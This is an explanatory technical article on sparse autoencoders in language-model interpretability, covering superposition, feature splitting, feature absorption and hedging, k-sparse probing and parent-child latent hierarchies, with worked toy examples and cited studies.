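# Representing one concept as a group of sparse autoencoder features

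## Latents, features and concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, using a few active units from a large set. Many of these units, called latents, respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. Latents often don't match concepts one to one, although researchers commonly treat them that way. Several latents may share a concept, and how they divide it depends on the number of latents in the SAE, how strongly its training favours sparsity, and the random starting point of that training. One response is to represent each concept as a group of latents. This matters for using SAEs to monitor a model for properties such as deception, because a monitor built on one latent misses every case in which that latent doesn't activate.

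### Activation vectors and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation vector for every token, a list of $d$ numbers that can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, carry one such vector per token from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block with its own wider vector, each entry of which is a neuron.

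Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are the usual obstacle to interpreting a model one neuron at a time, which would be the simplest approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

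The most influential explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks that pass many input features through a narrow layer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a version in which a matrix $W$ compresses $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values, $h = Wx$. The network then approximates the inputs as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Up to $m$ features can have directions at right angles to one another, which prevents interference between them. Beyond $m$, the directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that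 few of them are present in any one input. Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Talk of directions presupposes a second idea, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view each feature has a fixed direction $\phi_i$, and the activation vector is approximately a sum of those directions,

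$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, on which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the part worth defending is that features add and scale, which leaves room for features that occupy more than one dimension.

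A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can identify the next token in one case out of four and must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though the model represents no features in overlapping directions.

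Work from 2026 goes further and disputes how polysemantic neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire, and finds a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE latents do. These results weaken the argument that MLP neurons can't be interpreted without an SAE. They are less relevant to the residual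 stream, where SAEs are often applied, because no operation there singles out individual axes and a feature may lie along any direction. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) still finds some genuinely polysemantic neurons, and adds that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. The same difficulty arises for latents.

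### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector $h$ and passes it through two steps. The encoder computes one number per latent and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, which sets most of those numbers to zero:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the latents that remain active:

$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

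Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights and offsets. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and its size is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 numbers each.

Training pushes the SAE towards two goals at once. In the original form the quantity to minimise is

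$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on total activation. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. The decoder directions normally have length 1, and Barez and colleagues explain why: without that constraint the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty and leave the code no sparser. The penalty has a side effect, in that it pushes down the activations of latents that ought to be strongly active. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each input. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold, learned in training, below which its activation counts as zero.

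A small example SAE has three latents in two dimensions, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. For the activation vector $h = (3.1, 3.9)$, the encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 4.98$. A top-k SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the third number, so $z = (0, 0, 4.98)$ and the reconstruction is $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) \approx (2.99, 3.98)$, with a squared error of about 0.02. The first two latents together would reconstruct $h$ exactly, but both would have to be active. A penalty on the sum of the activations can also favor the one-latent code. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.1 \times 7.0 = 0.70$ for the exact two-latent code and $0.02 + 0.1 \times 4.98 \approx 0.52$ for the one-latent code. In both cases, the first latent is inactive even though $h$ has a large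 component along its direction.

This objective rewards short, accurate descriptions of activation vectors and does not refer to concepts. Whether the resulting latents match anything a person or the model would treat as a unit is a separate, empirical question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a trained SAE supplies a sparse basis that fits the training data, but does not establish that this basis is the only one.

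### What a latent stands for

Papers on SAEs often use "feature" for three different things that need separate names. A latent is a learned unit of the SAE, with an encoder that determines when it is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature belongs to the model under study; Barez and colleagues require that it both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with that concept. A concept is a property that a person can state and label, such as "starts with S". Any two of these can fail to correspond. For example, a model may represent something people have no word for, and a latent may reflect a regularity in the training text that the model never uses.

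Ablation is the standard check for the second possibility. The experimenter sets a latent's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with the original. When Bricken and colleagues did this to a latent for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Joshi and colleagues caution that such a result supports a claim about the prompts tested but does not show that the latent is the only place where the model handles the concept.

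A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from the activation vector. Someone must choose the concept and collect the labels, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but does not show whether the model uses it.

SAE training uses no labels, so researchers have to label the latents afterwards, and a dictionary usually has too many to label by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic automatic procedure in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. A language model receives texts on which a latent is highly active and texts on which it is not, and names what the first set has in common. A language model then marks whether that concept is present in each of a further batch of texts, and the label's score measures how well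 these marks agree with the latent's actual activations. Joshi and colleagues note that a label can predict activations well without establishing what the latent means, and that such scores can be high even on random structure.

### What activating texts leave out

Two standard measures, precision and recall, show what the procedure misses. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that are detected. Suppose a latent is active on 50 texts, 45 of which contain the concept, and the whole corpus has 90 texts that contain it. Precision is 45/50, or 0.9, and recall is 45/90, or 0.5. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.64 here, and is high only when both are high.

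The latent looks nearly flawless to someone who reads only the 50 activating texts. Finding the 45 missed texts requires knowing, without relying on the latent, where the concept occurs. Anthropic's researchers, who call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity", say that sensitivity has been harder to measure for this reason. The scoring step could in principle expose misses, since it includes texts on which the latent does not activate. But if the concept is rare and those texts are sampled at random, few of them will contain it.

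Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated the gap without relying on labels. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating excerpts, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 by a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts, so the quality of the new texts does not seem to explain the failures.

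About 6% of well-labelled latents is a modest share, but the test was lenient. It measured recall on texts that closely resemble the latent's own examples, and a person's concept will often be broader than those examples. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude latents that were rarely active or that depended on longer context, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

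### The single-latent assumption

Treating one latent as one concept means making three claims: the latent is active whenever the concept is present (perfect recall), it is active only then (perfect precision), and every well-trained dictionary contains a latent with the same function (stability). No one expects a real latent to meet these claims exactly, so the important questions are how far latents fall short and whether the shortfalls follow a pattern.

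Bricken and colleagues tested a version of each claim on a handful of latents, chosen because their concepts were easy to define by computer. The Arabic-script latent did well on precision. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5, so the measured precision depends on the threshold for counting the latent as active.

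To test stability, they trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random seed, trained a dictionary on it, and found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original. One hand-picked latent shows that such a counterpart can exist, but is little evidence of how often one does, and later comparisons across training seeds found many latents with no counterpart. When two dictionaries describe the same model, researchers more often compare decoder directions, and count two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions passes a threshold, often 0.7. Matching latents one by one can understate how much two dictionaries share, because different sets of directions can have the same span, which is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the whole plane, and so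 do $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, though the two pairs have no direction in common.

The Arabic latent's weakness was recall, and its misses followed a pattern. In a sample of texts, it did not activate on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. When the model split a character into two tokens, a third latent activated on the first token and the main latent only on the second. The dictionary captured Arabic script fairly well, but it did so with several latents, a pattern that feature splitting and feature absorption produce systematically.

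## Feature splitting and feature absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific latents where a smaller dictionary has one general latent. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent that activates on them already includes the general direction. Both spread a concept over several latents. The latents produced by splitting are usually easy to find, but those that absorb a concept often look unrelated to it.

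### First reports of splitting

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Of the middle dictionary's three, one was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding the strings. Together, the three were active on roughly the same tokens as the smallest dictionary's single latent.

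The latents produced by these splits also differ in which next tokens they make more likely. The model's tokenizer joins adjacent digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another in a base64 string, and the latent for digits raises the probability of a digit coming next much less than the latent for letters does. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose promotes general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in the largest dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

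In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest, including a group about earthquakes, so not every new latent comes from a split.

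Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with one latent. Another view is that some of the specific latents don't match real features, and that SAEs learn them because they make the activations sparser. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Demian Till's work on this possibility and gives the example of an SAE that learns a latent for "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle". Counting latents in dictionaries of different sizes can't show which view is right, because both predict more specific latents as the dictionary grows.

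Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through the three dictionaries and found that latents at one size could both split and merge at the next. Following the branches of one latent from a small dictionary is therefore not enough to find the group for a concept in a large one.

### Detecting a split with sparse probes

Systematic detection requires a concept whose true cases are known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a token, which can be determined from its spelling. They worked mostly with Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They applied the probes and SAEs to the residual stream at the new word's token.

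Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a linear probe on only $k$ latents. To choose them, they first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They train an ordinary probe on those $k$ alone, and repeat this for $k$ from 1 to 15. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split.

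For example, in one layer 0 dictionary of 16,000 latents, latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". The probe's F1 score rises by about 0.08 when it can use two latents instead of one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, no added latent raises the score by as much as 0.01, so a probe with one latent performs nearly as well as a probe with a small group. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 for the increase in F1 separates split letters from unsplit ones well. They also found more splits in sparser dictionaries, which have a lower L0 (the average number of latents active on a token).

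A split like this does little harm because both latents align with the probe, each has a short and accurate description, and together they cover the letter. The choice between one latent and two depends on how fine a distinction the user wants.

Not every concept divides this neatly, which makes groups harder to form. Chanin and colleagues took the best single latent for each letter and found that the average F1 score varied widely between dictionaries and never matched the linear probe's. Latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, and latents in dense ones tended to have the reverse. Absorption causes part of the missing recall.

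### Absorption in a two-feature example

Suppose a model represents two features along orthogonal unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. The parent feature, $f_1$, is present in 25% of inputs. The child feature, $f_2$, is present in 5% of inputs, and only when the parent is also present. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child could be "is the word 'short'". An SAE with two latents can assign one to each feature. The parent latent is then active on 25% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, for an average of 0.30 active latents per input.

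The SAE can also use a sparser code, in which the child latent's decoder direction becomes $f_1 + f_2$ and the parent latent switches off whenever the child is present. The child latent alone then reconstructs, with no error, the inputs that used to need both latents, and the average number of active latents per input falls to 0.25.

| | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | Parent latent active | Parent latent active |
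| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | Both latents active | Child latent active |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average summed activation, decoder directions of length 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

The summed activation falls less than the count. Because $f_1 + f_2$ has length $\sqrt 2$, a child latent with a decoder direction of length 1 needs an activation of about 1.41 to add it. The average summed activation is $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27$. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which gives the same 0.27. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty under either convention.

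Absorption lowers the parent latent's recall. The latent is active on 20% of inputs, but the parent feature is present in 25%, so the latent detects 80% of the true cases. Its precision is still perfect, so the texts that activate it don't reveal the cases it misses.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training finds this code. They generated activation vectors from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one of the rarer features was made a child of the common one, with its overall frequency still at 5%, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two features. The SAE had enough latents for every feature, and the feature directions didn't overlap, so neither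 a shortage of latents nor superposition explains the result.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The same authors also give a proof. They consider a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0, no absorption, to 1, full absorption. The encoder directions of the two latents are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the decoder directions are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The SAEs use ReLU and have no offsets. If only the parent is present, the activations are $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is exactly $f_1$. If both features are present,

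$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that the parent is present alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are present. The expected sum of activations is

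$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Any penalty on this sum therefore pushes the SAE towards full absorption, provided that the child ever occurs. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$ the sum goes from 0.30 to 0.25. Rescaling the decoder directions to length 1 changes the expression to $p_{10} + p_{11}(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2})$. This also falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, so the argument survives with a smaller saving.

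The proof compares SAEs within one family, so it does not rule out a better arrangement outside it. It also assumes the directions are at right angles and features are always equally strong when present. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves results about SAEs under similar assumptions, and warns that such theorems identify principles but do not exactly describe SAEs trained on real activations.

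Chanin and colleagues found a milder version, which they call partial absorption, when they relaxed the assumptions in trained toy SAEs. When the strength of the parent feature varies, the child latent cannot always supply the right amount of it, because it adds parent and child in a fixed ratio. The parent latent then makes up the difference. In one run, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent was present alone, 0.22 when both features were present at full strength, 0.12 when the parent's strength fell to 0.90, and zero when it fell to 0.75. A detector that ignores weak activations would miss the parent in all three cases where the child was present.

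Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. The effect doesn't depend on a penalty on activations either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy top-k SAE, where absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

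The word "absorption" has a second use that is almost the reverse of this one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a dictionary that keeps a general latent and loses the specific ones. In their model each child direction is the parent direction plus a component of its own, with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are present at once, a dictionary of child latents reconstructs the input exactly with $k$ active latents. A single parent latent leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. With a cost of $\lambda$ per active latent, the parent latent is the cheaper option when

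$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1.0 with two children present and about 0.67 with four. With only one child present, there is no finite threshold, and the child latent always wins. This is the case in the first-letter task, where each token is only one word. Because each of these child latents contains the parent direction, the outcome that Zhang and colleagues contrast with absorption closely resembles what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The rest of this section uses the word in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

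### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues most closely examined a case from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S and reaches an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", although the model can output the word's first letter and the linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which activates on variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", activates instead.

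The geometry suggests that latent 1085, which detects the word "short", also carries information about the word's first letter. Its activity on "short" alone does not show this, because a latent for that word should be active on it. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as strongly active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the tokens it detects, so the two latents add similar amounts along the probe direction.

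Ablation gives more direct evidence. Chanin and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured the correct letter as that letter's logit (the model's raw score for it as the next token) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They then ablated the latents one at a time by setting each to zero. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations so that it wouldn't affect the answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect near 0.5.

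Another possible explanation was that the model may need to identify a word before it can spell it, and latent 1085 mattered only because it identifies the word. But the large effect disappeared when the ablation was repeated after removing the component along the "starts with S" probe from latent 1085's direction. The model had therefore been using the part of latent 1085 that points towards "starts with S".

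Chanin and colleagues tried to edit the model's answer by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and giving the latent for another letter its usual activation. In the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, this often changed the letter that the model predicted. However, the averages hid differences between tokens, with the answer changing completely for some and not at all for others. Absorption would produce uneven results like these, because zeroing the main latent removes nothing when another latent has absorbed the letter's direction. The experiment did not test whether this explains the failures.

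### How often absorption occurs

To go from one word to a rate, Chanin and colleagues first use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for each letter, so that an ordinary split such as uppercase and lowercase L does not count as absorption. They then collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is correct, up to 200 for each letter. On each token they estimate the effect of ablating every latent with integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating each in turn. They count a case of absorption when the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The result is

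$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorption cases}}{\text{number of true positives of the linear probe}}.$$

If the probe correctly identifies ten tokens that start with S, and the main latents miss three of them because of absorption, the absorption rate is 30%. The denominator leaves out tokens that the probe gets wrong, so the rate does not penalise an SAE for missing information that a linear probe cannot find in the activations either.

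They applied this to all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs of the two sizes in layers 0 to 17. They also trained SAEs with an activation penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and top-k SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested. It was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones. Its rate differed widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

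The toy example explains the trend with sparsity, since a stronger preference for few active latents increases the benefit of leaving the parent latent off. Size probably matters because a larger dictionary has room for latents that respond to rarer words, and each of these can absorb the letter direction. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which fits the trend with size.

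Choosing a better L0 does not remove the problem. Average F1 across letters was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, so a single L0 can't suit every concept in a dictionary.

The measured rate is probably too low. The metric counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all, which excludes partial absorption, and if one latent has a dominant effect, which excludes cases where several latents share the missing direction. Absorption may also continue after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, but the method can't detect it there. By then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it must answer, so changing the word's activations has little effect on the output.

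Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, adapted the measure after they inspected dictionaries by hand and found absorption that the original had missed. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, the new version replaces ablation with each latent's contribution along the probe direction. For latent $i$, activation vector $h$ and probe direction $p$, the relevant share is

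$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{h \cdot p}.$$

If the main latents do not account for all of $h \cdot p$, the measure calculates how much of the remainder comes from other latents. It can therefore detect weak activation of the main latent, several absorbing latents at once, and absorption in late layers. However, it no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent's information, because a latent may contribute to the probe direction without affecting the answer.

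The trend with sparsity also appears under this measure. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) cites the SAEBench results as evidence of high absorption at low L0. Most of this evidence concerns spelling, where every token has a known answer and the specific latents correspond to single words, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends similar tests to families of concepts. Spelling is unusual because almost any word can be a special case of its first letter, so absorption rates from this task may not carry over to concepts with fewer or less regular special cases.

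### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that smaller dictionaries bring a different problem, which they call feature hedging. If the SAE has no latent available for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latent for a correlated one.

The parent and child from the earlier example show how this happens when the SAE has only one latent. Let its encoder and decoder share a single direction of length 1, $l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. A latent that represents the parent alone has $\theta = 0$. It reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child entirely, for an expected squared error of 0.05. For other small angles the expected error is

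$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta \approx 13°$. The best single latent therefore contains roughly one part child to four parts parent. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the ratio of child to parent was also about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not reduce hedging, because the child feature occurs only with the parent, so mixing it into the parent's latent does not make that latent active on more inputs. Hedging occurs because the reconstruction error is lower when the latent approximates both features than when it represents one exactly. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and appears once the SAE has a latent for each feature. It subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder and leaves that latent's decoder unchanged, while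 hedging adds the child to both.

Hedging requires only that features be correlated. In one toy case, the second feature could occur without the first but was more common with it. The latent mixed the two features under a weak sparsity penalty and represented only the first under a strong one. When the second feature was instead less common with the first, the latent included a negative component of the second, and a stronger penalty did not change this. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first correctly, and the decoder bias accounted for the average contribution of the second.

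To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same extra tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured how much of the difference between the two SAEs' old latents lay in the span of the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far greater at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as dictionaries grew but did not reach zero at any size tested.

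A single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 latents came to respond to code that loads style sheets into web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in links to style sheets. It had apparently contained part of the more specific feature.

Increasing the dictionary size therefore reduces hedging, in which latents blend features together, but leaves more gaps in the general latents. Some training methods reduce absorption by making a small part of the dictionary reconstruct the input alone, but that part hedges more because it behaves like a small dictionary.

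### When a group restores recall

In the two-feature example, a group containing both latents detects the parent feature without error. The parent latent is active on 20% of inputs and the child latent on the other 5% where the parent feature occurs, so the rule "either is active" detects every occurrence. The rule makes no false detections because the child feature never occurs without the parent. For the same reason, adding latent 1085 to a group for "starts with S" recovers the word "short" with little risk to precision.

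The repair introduces false positives when the child can occur without the parent. If 5% of the child's occurrences lack the parent, the child latent is active without the parent on 0.25% of all inputs. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, so adding the child latent to the group lowers precision to about 99%. This loss is small for one latent, but it grows with the number of loosely related latents in the group and with how often they are active.

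Hedging is harder to repair by adding latents to the group, because the mixed-in feature has no latent of its own to add or subtract. In a strict hierarchy, hedging does not reduce the parent latent's recall, since the parent latent activates more strongly when the child feature is present. If the features are only correlated, the latent can respond to the wrong feature when it occurs alone, and adding more latents that detect the concept will not remove those false detections.

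The main obstacle to finding absorbing latents with k-sparse probing is the number of latents involved. For example, a parent latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.80 has an F1 score of 0.889. If one child latent accounts for all the missed cases, adding it raises F1 to 1. This 0.11 gain exceeds the 0.03 threshold, so k-sparse probing would count the child as part of a split and include it among the main latents. If 20 children each account for 1% of the true cases, adding the first raises F1 only to 0.895. The search would stop with the parent alone, even though adding all 20 would restore perfect recall. From this starting point, a latent must recover about 5% of all true cases to pass the threshold.

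In practice, the boundary between splitting and absorption depends partly on how many cases each latent covers. K-sparse probing finds the few latents that cover many cases and leaves out the many that cover few. Lowering the threshold would admit more of them, but also more latents whose small gains are due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that setting a group of latents to zero fully removes a concept's influence from a model's activations only if the group contains every latent that represents the concept. They tested groups of up to 500 latents and treated 20 as a practical size for a person to analyse by hand.

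A latent's direction alone is weak evidence that it is one of the group's missing members. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Among 16,000 random directions, around 130 would exceed 0.05 by chance. A latent at 0.05 would therefore not stand out, although one at 0.12, like the latent for "short", would. To separate low-similarity absorbing latents from unrelated ones, researchers need to check how active they are on missed cases and what happens when they are ablated.

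Both checks need examples where the concept is known to be present but the main latents do not activate. For first-letter concepts, the spelling of each token in the vocabulary shows whether the concept is present, and each absorbing latent covers one word or a few close variants. There is no comparable list of cases for a concept such as deception, and a latent that activates where the main latents do not may have a label that doesn't suggest the concept, just as the label "short" doesn't suggest the letter S.

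## Parent and child features

The latent for "short" belongs in a group for "starts with S" because every "short" token starts with S. If researchers could detect such implications between latents, they could find a group's missing members without a list of cases where the concept applies. They could also arrange the group as a tree, with general latents above specific ones. Both uses require a way to tell real parent-child pairs from coincidences, and a dictionary that still contains general latents after training.

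### Testing for implication

A child feature is present only when its parent is present. The usual test for latents is activation coverage, the share of the child latent's active tokens on which the parent latent is also active:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_p > 0 \text{ and } z_c > 0}{\text{number of tokens with } z_c > 0}.$$

A pair passes if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier methods for finding hierarchies in SAEs back to this test and argues that the test is necessary but not sufficient.

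A true parent-child pair can fail this test. In the earlier example with parent $f_1$ and child $f_2$, coverage is 1 if each feature has its own latent. Under full absorption it is 0, because the parent latent does not activate on inputs where the child latent does. The test therefore misses the pairs in which the child latent would add most to the group's recall.

One feature can also imply another by accident of the data. Suppose the only Welsh texts in a corpus are legal notices. "Welsh" then implies "legal" on every training token, and an SAE can make its activations sparser by adding the legal direction to the Welsh latent, just as it would for a real parent and child. The error appears only on other Welsh text, such as a novel. The geometry of the model's representations may not distinguish accidental implications from real ones either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models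 Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a vector, successive principal components separate branches of a word taxonomy from coarse to fine, and the same pattern extends to language models.

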